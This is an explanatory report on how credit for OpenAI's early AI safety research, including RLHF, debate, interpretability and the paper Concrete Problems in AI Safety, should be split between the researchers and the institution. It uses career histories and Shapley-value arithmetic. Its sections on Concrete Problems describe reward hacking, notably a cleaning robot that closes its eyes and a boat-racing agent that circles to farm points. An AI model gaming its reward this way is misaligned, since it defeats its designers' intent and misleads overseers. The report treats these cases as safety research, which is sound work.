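# Credit for OpenAI's early safety research: the researchers or the institution

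## Who did the work, and where were they employed?

In its early years, OpenAI employed several of the people who built up AI safety as a technical field, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Geoffrey Irving all worked there at some point between 2016 and 2021. Jan Leike arrived in 2021, just as Christiano left.

Much current safety research goes back to their projects. One of these, training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, became a standard step in making chatbots. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, calls it "today's primary alignment technique". In 2021 Christiano told the podcast host Daniel Filan that alignment means "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do".

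OpenAI paid these people and gave them computers and colleagues, but they might have done the same work at Google, at a university or on their own, or somebody else might have done it a little later. Any attempt to judge whether the work depended on OpenAI has to start with who worked where, and when.

### Three laboratories in 2016

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, with a billion dollars in pledges and a stated intention to publish its research. In 2016, researchers who wanted big computers and strong colleagues could also look to two older labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain, Google's in-house group for deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks), had started in California in 2011 and could use Google's data centres. DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, had belonged to Google since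 2014, and in March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest go players in the world. Google merged the two labs in 2023 under the name Google DeepMind.

### Some machine learning terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training it means giving it examples, or letting it act, and changing those numbers slightly after each attempt so that later attempts go a little better.

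In reinforcement learning, a network acts and receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Engineers usually write the rule for the reward by hand, which works well for a video game with points but badly for a goal like "be helpful". A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it can write by predicting one piece after another. Training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a network, accounts for much of the cost of training and so limits who can train the largest models.

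### The five lines of work

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five practical ways machine learning systems could cause accidents. For example, a cleaning robot might break a vase because its reward covers only the cleaning.

Learning from human preferences needs no hand-written reward. A person picks the better of two samples of the system's behaviour, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to score highly with the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

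RLHF is limited because it depends on a person being able to tell which behaviour is better. Two of the five lines of work belong to scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided.

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, gives the parts to AI assistants and combines their answers. The AI is then trained to give the combined answer directly, and the improved AI serves as the assistant in the next round.

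In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Irving's *Selected papers* describes the hope that systems trained this way could learn tasks well beyond human ability while staying in line with human preferences.

Interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. In his work on networks that recognise images, for example, Olah looked for single units that respond to curves or dogs' heads, and studied how the network builds complicated units from simple ones.

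### The careers

| Researcher | Before OpenAI | At OpenAI | Afterwards, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student, University of California, Berkeley, to 2017 | 2017 to start of 2021 | Alignment Research Center (founder), from 2021; US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from 2024; OpenAI Foundation board, from September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Baidu, 2014 to 2015; Google Brain, 2015 to 2016 | Mid-2016 to end of 2020 | Anthropic (co-founder and chief executive), from 2021 |
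| Chris Olah | Google Brain, about 2015 to 2018 | 2018 to end of 2020 | Anthropic (co-founder), from 2021 |
| Jan Leike | Doctoral student, Australian National University, to 2016; University of Oxford, 2016; DeepMind, about 2016 to 2020 | Start of 2021 to May 2024 | Anthropic, from May 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain, to 2017 | Mid-2017 to about 2019 | DeepMind, about 2019 to December 2023; UK AI Security Institute, April 2024 to 2026; Resolution (co-founder and chief scientist), from 2026 |

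The rows for Christiano and Irving are the most reliable, because both men have written about their own moves. The dates for Amodei, Olah and Leike could be off by some months, but not by enough to change who was at OpenAI when a given paper came out.

The most useful single source is Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, with Amodei as his manager. Irving joined in the middle of that year and in 2018 started a larger team to train language models on human feedback. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and Leike took it over when Christiano left at the start of 2021 to go back to theory. This succession is weak evidence for crediting either the institution or the researchers. The team continued through two changes of leader in about three years, including the departure of its founder, which suggests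 the institution deserves credit. But each new leader was another of the same five people, and Leike came from DeepMind already experienced in the subject.

Christiano wrote this account to defend the work against critics who thought it had sped up AI more than it had made AI safe. That gave him a reason to present the research as valuable, but much less reason to misstate the dates or the order of team leaders, and other sources agree with him on these. Introducing him in 2021, Filan also said that Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI, where he "eventually" ran the language model alignment team.

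Short official biographies are less careful. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, says Christiano "led alignment research at OpenAI" from 2017 to 2021. By his own account, he began as a member of Amodei's group, and Irving ran the language model work for much of that period. The difference hardly matters in a press notice, but it matters here because it determines whose absence we have to imagine when assigning credit.

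Of the five, Irving had the most varied career before OpenAI. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists work on computational physics and geometry at the film studios Pixar and Weta Digital, among other places, and then a job at Google Brain, where he co-led a project on proving theorems with neural networks. He also co-wrote the paper on TensorFlow, Google's software for running neural networks across many machines, so he already knew large-scale computing when he joined OpenAI.

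Irving spent two years at OpenAI, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). That would date his move to DeepMind to about 2019, which fits Christiano's order of events. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. The Reflection Team was probably the language model team that Christiano inherited.

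Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the British government's AI institute and officially started in April 2024, after some months of family travel and mathematics. Hogarth (2024) announced the appointment in February 2024, in *AI Safety Institute*. By August 2026 Irving was introducing himself as chief scientist of Resolution, in a public debate that gustaf (2026) wrote up in *Transcript*.

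The dates in the OpenAI column show that the five were never all there together. Amodei, Christiano, Irving and Olah overlapped only from some time in 2018 until Irving left, perhaps a year, and Leike was not there during that period. Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei sketched their disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew, and Irving doubted that this would hold once models passed human level.

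The staff also included people besides the five. Christiano credits Alec Radford with helping him build a first language model prototype in 2017, and Ryan Lowe with leading the later effort to put the results into products. Irving hired Beth Barnes, who ran experiments in which people debated physics problems before a judge. These colleagues make it harder to choose between "the researchers" and "the institution", because they too were individuals who might have worked elsewhere, but from Christiano's or Irving's point of view they were part of what OpenAI provided.

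### Christiano's return to OpenAI

One of the five now has a post at OpenAI again. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. The OpenAI Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models, but takes no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations. In mid-November, Constantin (2026) still described him as a board member in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

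Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board is an oversight role and adds nothing to the research of 2017 to 2021, but it does affect how to read him as a witness. He wrote his account of the RLHF years in 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI, when he had no seat on its board. From September 2026 onwards, he writes about the company's past as one of its directors.

### Work that began before OpenAI or outside it

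Comparing the table with the dates of the research shows that several of these results came from work that began before their authors joined OpenAI, or from joint work with another institution. This affects the whole question of credit.

*Concrete Problems* had six authors, and only one, John Schulman, gave OpenAI as his affiliation. Christiano published his first post on training AI from human evaluations in 2015, as a doctoral student, two years before he joined OpenAI full-time. He already expected simple versions of the idea to have problems, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions, and amplification is one of his answers to that difficulty. OpenAI and DeepMind jointly produced the 2017 paper that made learning from human preferences work in practice, and Leike worked on it at DeepMind. Olah spent years at Google Brain making pictures of what neural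 networks respond to before OpenAI hired him in 2018.

Debate is the hardest of the five to place. Irving published the proposal in 2018 with two OpenAI colleagues, Christiano and Amodei, so it appears to have been OpenAI work from the start. But Christiano recalls that Irving was already "excited about starting with RLHF and then going beyond it using debate" when he joined in mid-2017. Irving may have brought the idea with him, but this recollection fits equally well with the idea taking shape during his first months there, in conversation with Christiano, who had been thinking about the same problem for at least two years.

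The extension of RLHF to language models is the only piece of work done entirely at OpenAI during this early period. Christiano and Radford tried it in 2017 and judged the prototype too unpromising to scale up. Irving's team started again in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019, while colleagues were building GPT-2, the company's best-known language model of the time.

Christiano had the idea in 2015, but that early date deserves only limited weight. Before 2017, he writes, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, and many alignment researchers agreed. A working system changed their minds, and he built it after he had joined OpenAI, with help from DeepMind.

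## How can credit be divided between a researcher and an employer?

To decide how much of the credit for Christiano's work on human feedback belongs to OpenAI, we have to judge what would have happened if he had worked somewhere else, which the dates of the work don't settle.

There are really three such judgements, and people often run them together:

1. What would the researcher have done elsewhere?
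2. What would OpenAI have produced without the researcher?
3. Would anyone else have reached the result, and when?

Whether a researcher would have done the work elsewhere is a separate question from whether OpenAI could have done it without them, or whether someone else would have done it. A researcher who would have done well anywhere may still have been indispensable to OpenAI. And if a university group was only a few months behind, neither the researcher nor OpenAI made much difference to whether the result exists today. These questions also need different evidence. Showing that Christiano would have done the work anyway requires knowing his plans and other job options, while showing that somebody would have done it requires knowing what rival groups were working on.

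### Credit, delay and replacement

Much of the writing on this comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes a definition from *Doing Good Better*, by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders: the good you achieve is the difference between what happens because of your actions and what would have happened anyway. This difference is a person's or institution's counterfactual credit. Suppose a chemist finds a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year. If she hadn't found it, doctors would have kept using an older drug that saves 700, so her counterfactual credit is 300 lives a year.

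If a rival would have found the same drug two years later, the chemist's achievement was to make it available sooner. Her credit is limited to the 600 lives the drug saved in that time, however long doctors go on prescribing it.

Replaceability depends on who else would have done the job. If the chemist had turned down her job, her laboratory would have hired the runner-up. If the runner-up would have found a drug that saves 950 lives a year, and the chemist's drug saves 1,000, she adds only 50 by taking the job. A full account would also include what the runner-up did instead and what the chemist could have done elsewhere.

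A result is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. If two laboratories find the same drug in the same week, removing either one would not change the outcome, so each gets zero counterfactual credit. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which would have been invented even if only one of Newton and Leibniz had worked on it.

Giving Newton and Leibniz zero credit for calculus seems wrong, since somebody did invent it. It also oversimplifies the history a bit. Newton had the main ideas in the 1660s but published no full account until 1704, while Leibniz published in 1684. Without Leibniz, other mathematicians would probably have waited years longer for calculus, so he deserves credit for making it available sooner, even if he deserves none for the idea.

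David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) analysed causes by asking what would have happened without them. Overdetermination, where each of two causes would have been enough on its own, is an awkward case for that approach. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, each with a shot that would have killed on its own. The victim would still have died if either one had held fire, yet somebody has clearly done harm. Parfit concluded that the two killed the victim together, since the victim would have lived if neither had fired.

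The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's language model team, which Irving, Christiano and Leike led in turn. If any of the three could have led the work, each has little counterfactual credit for leading it. But if none of them had been there, there might have been no team to lead, and nobody would notice this by considering each person's absence separately.

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an effect before a backup cause has to act. If one child throws a stone through a window while another stands ready to throw, most people would say that the first child broke the window, although it was going to break anyway. Most claims that "somebody else would have done it" describe preemption when they are about research. Having a backup may reduce the researchers' counterfactual credit to almost nothing, but they still did the work.

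### Why credit changes from stage to stage

A line of research passes through four stages, and an employer can matter a great deal at one and hardly at all at another. The first stage is the idea, meaning the first clear statement of a method. It needs little more than a salary and some conversation, and a doctoral student can come up with it. The second is the demonstration, the first experiment in which the method works. This takes engineering, some computing and, for learning from human preferences, people to do the judging. The third is scaling the method to large models, which few organisations own. The fourth is adoption by others, which depends on what they need and how much the inventors publish.

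As a starting assumption, the employer's share of the credit should therefore be smallest for the idea and largest for the scaling. The employer's share for the idea may be larger if a colleague there supplied half of it.

Researchers also become easier to replace as a method matures. Perhaps three people care about a method when it is first proposed, but hundreds of capable people have a reason to work on it once it improves products. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF matters more over time, but that it also becomes "increasingly overdetermined" that people would have done it. If he is right about the general pattern, the original researchers may deserve the least counterfactual credit for the most valuable stage.

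A long time can also pass between an idea and the next stage. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, is now standard. Richard Ngo (2026) writes in *What just happened?* that a researcher known as Janus knew about it more than a year before it became mainstream and, as Ngo understands it, did not spread the word for fear of speeding up AI. Others found it anyway. A commenter who had also pushed for keeping it quiet wrote that it was unclear whether the secrecy had made any difference. The researchers who made the technique famous were not the first to have the idea, so their credit is for the later stages.

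### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at OpenAI and the company together produce research worth 100 units of value. The researcher would have produced 60 elsewhere. OpenAI would have produced 10 on the same subject without the researcher, and nobody else would have produced anything.

Suppose a researcher and OpenAI together produce safety research with a value of 100. Without the researcher, the value would have been 10, so the researcher's counterfactual credit is 90. Without OpenAI, it would have been 60, so OpenAI's credit is 40. The two credits add up to 130, which is more than the total value of the research.

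The arithmetic is correct. Apart, the two would have produced 60 and 10, or 70 in all. The other 30 exists only because they worked together. Removing either party would eliminate it, so it is included in both credits. This double counting is misleading only if someone adds the credits together or takes 90 to mean nine tenths of the whole.

Christiano raised a similar problem in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where a critic had credited RLHF with a huge effect on investment in AI. He listed other things that had clearly mattered, such as decisions by Google's leaders and Microsoft's willingness to invest, and objected that all these influences had to add up to 100% of the variance, not 100,000%. This is a fair rule for anyone who divides credit into shares, but it is too strict for counterfactual credit. If several things were each necessary, each one gets credit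 for the whole effect.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a way of calculating each party's share. The share is the amount a party adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Researcher adds | OpenAI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, then OpenAI | 60 | 40 |
| OpenAI, then researcher | 90 | 10 |
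| Average (Shapley value) | 75 | 25 |

The shares now add up to 100. With two parties, this comes to the same thing as giving each what it would have produced alone and splitting the joint gain of 30 equally. For any number of parties, the share of party $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ parties, $S$ runs over every group that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is what that group would have produced by itself. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

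The calculation uses three judgements about what would have happened: the researcher would have produced 60 elsewhere, OpenAI 10 alone, and everybody else zero. Suppose instead that outsiders would have produced 50, including anything OpenAI could have managed without the researcher. That leaves 50 of the original 100 to divide. The researcher's share falls from 75 to 30, and OpenAI's from 25 to 20. The researcher loses more because outsiders would have done most of what the researcher could do alone.

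### The same case as a delay

Without OpenAI, the most likely outcome is often that the same work would have been done later. Suppose the researcher would have published the same paper from a university 18 months later. OpenAI then gets credit for the paper appearing 18 months sooner, but not for the paper itself.

The value of an 18-month head start depends on what people did with the paper in that time. If other groups built on it at once, later work may have happened 18 months sooner too. But if the next step required larger models, whose arrival didn't depend on the paper, having the idea earlier may not have sped up its uptake at all.

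Christiano has estimated his own effect in this way. He would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The guesses are consistent, since three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days. But both are about AI progress as a whole, and his work could have brought the first working demonstration of RLHF forward by two years even if it brought powerful AI forward by only four days.

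### For and against the Shapley value

The main argument for the Shapley value is that its shares add up to the total, parties who contribute equally get equal shares, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. Newton and Leibniz, for example, each get half the credit for calculus. The order in which the parties arrived also makes no difference. Sempere illustrates this with a government that builds vaccination clinics and a charity that reminds parents to use them. Whichever came second can look as if it did everything, because we take the other's work as given.

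EA Forum's *Shapley values* also makes a practical case for using them, to correct for several organisations counting the same achievement as their own. In Sempere's example, twenty people can either join one project worth 100, in which each is indispensable, or do separate projects worth 10 each. Anyone who wants the most counterfactual credit joins the big project and claims all 100. If everyone does that, the world gets 100 instead of 200. With Shapley values, each person in the big project gets a credit of only 5, so they all choose the separate projects.

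Sempere's hiring example is the closest to the question about OpenAI. It imagines an organisation with one post, worth 100, and several equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the organisation's counterfactual credit is 100 and each applicant's is zero, while the Shapley values are 75 for the organisation and 8.33 for each applicant. With only one applicant, the Shapley split is 50–50. The fewer people who could do the job, the more credit goes to the person who did it. Few people took training on human feedback seriously before 2017, so this would favour the researchers.

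But two of those three applicants get 8.33 for work they never did. Whether they deserve it depends on who counts as a party, and the Shapley value offers no guidance on that. In the invented case, suppose that OpenAI's computers and its other staff count as two separate parties, neither of any use without the other. Or suppose that the 60 depended on a job at DeepMind, that the researcher would have managed only 20 with no laboratory at all, and that DeepMind could have produced the same 10 as OpenAI without the researcher. The shares come out differently each time:

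| Parties | Researcher | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and OpenAI | 75 | 25 | not a party |
| Researcher, OpenAI's computers, OpenAI's other staff | 70 | 30 (15 each) | not a party |
| Researcher, OpenAI and DeepMind | 60 | 30 | 10 |

DeepMind gets 10 in the bottom row only because it was an alternative. Sempere reports a larger shift in the vaccination example, where the charity's share falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when the government is counted as ten necessary agencies instead of one party.

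The Shapley value also requires far more guesswork than counterfactual credit, for which we have to imagine only one unobserved world per party. Five researchers and OpenAI make six parties, who could form 63 groups, and the full Shapley calculation needs a value for each group.

The Shapley value can also be the wrong tool for choosing a job. Parfit described a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. Three others are going, and a fifth person will take your place if you don't join them. You could save ten other people elsewhere on your own. If you count your share of the miners as 25 lives, you go to the platform and the ten die. Parfit was attacking a cruder rule of equal shares, but the Shapley value leads to the same mistake because it credits you with 20 of the miners' lives, which is still more than ten. The simple counterfactual gives the right answer,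 because the miners will be saved whether or not you join, but the ten will be saved only if you go to them.

A defender can reply that the other rescuers have already made up their minds and only your choice is still open. With a single party, the Shapley value equals counterfactual credit, so the conflict disappears. That seems right, but it requires deciding whose choices are open before calculating credit. A researcher choosing between OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017 could take most other people's plans as given, but a historian dividing credit for what they all did has less reason to do so.

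### Can anyone judge what would have happened?

Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, doubts that people can make these judgements reliably. Events could have gone so many ways without a given piece of research that someone who wants to think well of it can nearly always imagine a worse outcome and conclude that the research helped. People with money, prestige or a sense of purpose at stake will tend to do this, often without noticing.

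Ngo thinks this happened at the AI companies, where staff could justify speeding up AI on the grounds that someone else would do it if they didn't. But people who had entered the field to make AI safe were deeply involved in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems that companies developed in 2022. The others who would have done it were largely people like themselves, with the same excuse. They were in the same position as Parfit's two gunmen, who can each truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway.

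In the comments, Ngo proposed a norm of treating any appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown enough integrity that one could trust them to speak out against their own employer.

One commenter agreed that such reasoning is hard and that rationalisation is probably common, but didn't see "a great alternative". Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the best version of this reply. He accepted that he was following much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and that he should change course if their work had made things worse. But he saw no way to find that out without assessing the work's effects in retrospect, including its benefits. Marks has an obvious interest in the answer, since Ngo's argument might mean he has to give up his line of work, but he is right that the assessment is unavoidable.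 Ngo also makes a sensible judgement about what would have happened without OpenAI, rejecting the journalist Karen Hao's claim that large language models could only have come from there because it ignores how quickly computing gets cheaper.

If readers refuse to judge who deserves the credit, it stays with the people and institution named on the paper, as if nobody else could have written it.

Ngo's objection is strongest against sweeping claims, such as that someone's career has made AI safer overall. Whether a particular paper would have appeared elsewhere within two years is a much narrower question, and there is relevant evidence: what rival groups published and when, what the experiments cost, and what the researchers did before and after. Evidence like this led Ngo to retract one claim. Ngo had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which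 describe how language models improve with size, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months.

The warning about self-serving answers still applies to the researchers' own accounts. One safeguard is to judge the good and bad effects of a piece of work by the same assumption about what would have happened without it. Another commenter described failing to do this as "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people take credit for the benefits and dismiss the harms as inevitable. If RLHF was about to arrive anyway, Christiano and OpenAI deserve little blame for making AI more profitable and equally little credit for the safety research that RLHF made possible.

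## Was Concrete Problems in AI Safety OpenAI research?

Only a small part of it was. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared on 21 June 2016, when OpenAI was six months old, and the two people who led the work were at Google Brain. OpenAI has a better claim to some of the later work, because it hired Amodei that summer and paid him to turn the paper's questions into experiments.

### The five problems

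Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) define an accident as unintended harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of an AI system. They sort accidents by what went wrong in the design. The designer may have trained the system to maximise the wrong measure of success, or objective. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, for example because a person has to inspect the result. Or the system may do damage because it is still learning or has learned from unsuitable data.

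From these causes they derive five problems, which they illustrate with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. They also suggest experiments for each.

| Problem | How the robot goes wrong | A suggested experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | Have a system move a block past randomly placed vases, without telling it to avoid them |
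| Reward hacking | It gets reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes | Let a system in a simulated world distort its own perceptions, and look for training methods that keep it on the task |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask about every object it finds, so it throws out something valuable | Show the system its reward on only 10% of attempts, and see if it learns nearly as fast |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build many small simulated worlds whose dangers a careful system could predict |
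| Distributional shift | It learned to clean factories, and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office | Train a speech recogniser that can tell when noise or an unfamiliar accent is making it unreliable |

Much of the paper reviews possible solutions and explains why the simple ones fail. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalise the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the world's present state, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. But the robot would then try to stop anyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. A third option is to penalise the robot for having influence, using a standard measure of how precisely it can control its surroundings. However, that measure assigns a single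 bit to a button that cuts off power to a million homes, the same as to any other button.

The treatment of distributional shift is more mathematical. Suppose inputs $x$ follow the distribution $p_0$ in training and $p^*$ in use. If the right answer for each input stays the same, the designer can correct for the change by weighting each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more. The resulting estimates become very unreliable when the two distributions are far apart, and the designer can't test the assumption that the right answers stay the same, so the system could fail without anyone noticing.

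For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests, among other things, training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions whenever the real reward is missing. This is close to the reward model that RLHF later used, and the paper cites 2014 robotics work that had already tried a version of the idea with human feedback.

Amodei and colleagues report no experiments, so the paper needed no computing power or trained models. Most of the experiments they suggest are small. They propose starting with standard exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart, then moving on to Atari games, work that a university laboratory could have managed in 2016.

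### Authors and funding

Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané listed Google Brain as their affiliation, and Amodei and Olah are marked on the first page as equal contributors. Jacob Steinhardt and Christiano were graduate students, at Stanford and Berkeley respectively. Schulman was the only author from OpenAI. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes him as sympathetic enough to safety to co-author the paper, but as someone who mainly worked on reinforcement learning.

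Amodei explained how the paper came about in a podcast that Conn (2016) recorded for the Future of Life Institute. At the Chinese company Baidu, he had worked on speech recognisers that did very well on clear, unaccented American speech and terribly on anything else. He grew more concerned while later working at Google, and gave the example of the company's photo software, which had labelled some Black people as gorillas. He found research on such failures scattered across fields that rarely referred to one another, so he wanted to review it in one place and set out what to do next.

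Years later, Anthropic's co-founders discussed the paper's origins in a recorded conversation called *Building Anthropic*. Amodei recalled starting it with Olah at Google, partly to put off another project he has since forgotten. Another speaker, almost certainly Olah, called it "almost a kind of political project" and remembered talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. The paper's acknowledgements thank the Google Brain team for a supportive environment and for encouraging publication. Both accounts can be true, but the speaker's recollection suggests that he had to work for some of that support.

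The acknowledgements also list Christiano's funding, a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk had paid for most of that grant programme in 2015, so one of OpenAI's founders was already funding this kind of safety research before OpenAI existed. According to the acknowledgements, Christiano did "a minority" of his work at OpenAI and as a contractor for Theiss Research, a nonprofit that hosts independent researchers. The paper doesn't list OpenAI's share separately, but it must be less than half of Christiano's contribution.

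"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks 29 people for feedback or discussion. Four were at OpenAI (Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and Ian Goodfellow), and at least ten worked for Google or DeepMind, including Irving, who was then at Google Brain.

### Where the ideas came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* credits informal writing by two of its authors with inspiring parts of the paper. Its reference list identifies this writing as a 2015 essay by Steinhardt and a 2015 blog by Christiano called *AI Control*.

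Steinhardt published *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* in June 2015, six months before OpenAI's founders announced it. Under the heading "Fragile", he describes what *Concrete Problems* calls distributional shift. His example is a program for finding names in text, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 58% on a similar-looking dataset. Under "Mis-optimization", he warns that a very capable AI could harm people by pursuing too narrow a goal, a concern that includes much of what *Concrete Problems* discusses as side effects and reward hacking. He also argues that AI systems learn facts more easily than values, because a wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, but experience may never correct a wrong value. Christiano commented on a draft, so the two were already discussing these subjects.

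Most of the section on scalable oversight came from Christiano's blog. According to a footnote, the discussion of learning from occasional rewards "draws heavily" on one of his essays. He may have written that essay after 2015, when he had begun to do some work at OpenAI, but the Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth* describes this line of research as work he did as a doctoral student at Berkeley.

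Other researchers had studied the remaining problems. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, wrote in 2012 about AI systems with reduced impact. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau published a model of reward hacking in which a system tampers with its own perceptions. The reward hacking experiment suggested in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" builds on that model. The paper calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems and refers readers to existing reviews.

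All five problems had therefore appeared in print in some form before OpenAI opened. The paper's contribution was to collect them in one list, explain them in the language of modern machine learning and suggest experiments.

Somebody else might have made such a list. In the same year, Taylor (2016) and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, set out eight research areas covering similar problems. But they wanted solutions that would still work on systems far more capable than any at the time, including guarantees that a system would eventually make no significant mistakes. Few machine learning researchers in 2016 would have known how to start on this agenda, so it was a poor substitute for a list of experiments they could run right away.

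The authors also didn't need OpenAI to bring them together. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that four of the six were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then ran. Steinhardt was already its science adviser in August 2015, according to *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (Open Philanthropy, 2015). Amodei and Olah had desks next to each other at Google Brain.

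### How the laboratories announced it

OpenAI didn't present the paper as its own. *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which Christiano and Brockman wrote for OpenAI's website, describes a paper "led by Google Brain researchers", with co-authors from OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. This is the best single piece of evidence about who was in charge, because a young laboratory had good reason to make its part sound larger. Although the paper lists Christiano under Berkeley, his byline on the post shows that he was close enough to OpenAI by June 2016 to speak for it.

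Google shared credit just as generously. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented the paper as joint work and named OpenAI and the two universities alongside Google.

Other people mostly credited Google. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, mentioned OpenAI as a source of co-authors, and Karnofsky wrote that Google Research had released the paper in collaboration with the others. The authors thank both of them for comments, so neither was a complete outsider, but both probably knew who had done the work. The trade press also credited Google, as in eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016).

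### What OpenAI can claim

OpenAI's best claim to credit is that it helped the paper gain acceptance. In *Building Anthropic*, Olah says the plan was to collect problems that people already found reasonable and then recruit credible authors from several institutions. Schulman suited this plan because he was a respected researcher and OpenAI was the only company on the title page other than Google. If he had said no, the authors could have asked someone at DeepMind, where Orseau and Shane Legg had already commented on the paper. Google owned DeepMind, so the author list would have looked less independent, but the paper probably wouldn't have come out much later or persuaded many fewer people.

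Google's name was harder to replace. Amodei said in the podcast that the press coverage was better than he had expected, with headlines about Google getting practical about AI concerns. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of worries about long-term AI risk, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". MIRI, which shared those worries, called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". The same paper by Steinhardt and Christiano alone, both doctoral students, would probably have received far less attention.

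After the paper came out, OpenAI gave Amodei time to follow it up. By the end of August 2016 he was working there on experiments to test the five problems in real systems, and he said several people had approached him since he joined, wanting to work on the same topics. That December, he and Jack Clark, who had covered the paper as a reporter before joining OpenAI, published an example of reward hacking. OpenAI had trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

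This experiment was a more persuasive example of the problem than the imaginary robot, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. But it needed only a video game and an ordinary reinforcement learning program, so Amodei could have run it at Google.

DeepMind also took up the paper without OpenAI's help. In November 2017, Leike, Krakovna and six colleagues there released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds that tested for four of the five problems. A year later, Leike and others at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a plan for training AI systems on human feedback. They listed *Concrete Problems* among the earlier papers whose definitions they built on. Without OpenAI, *Concrete Problems* would probably have come out at about the same time, though some of the follow-up experiments might have appeared some months later.

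### What lasted

Olah now thinks that the list of problems "hasn't held up that well" and that they weren't really the right ones, but he still considers the paper important as an exercise in building consensus. His criticism is more convincing than his praise because he is judging his own work, and people seldom volunteer that they picked the wrong problems. Ngo, who is much more critical of what Amodei did later, also treats the paper as an early step in the field's move towards experiments.

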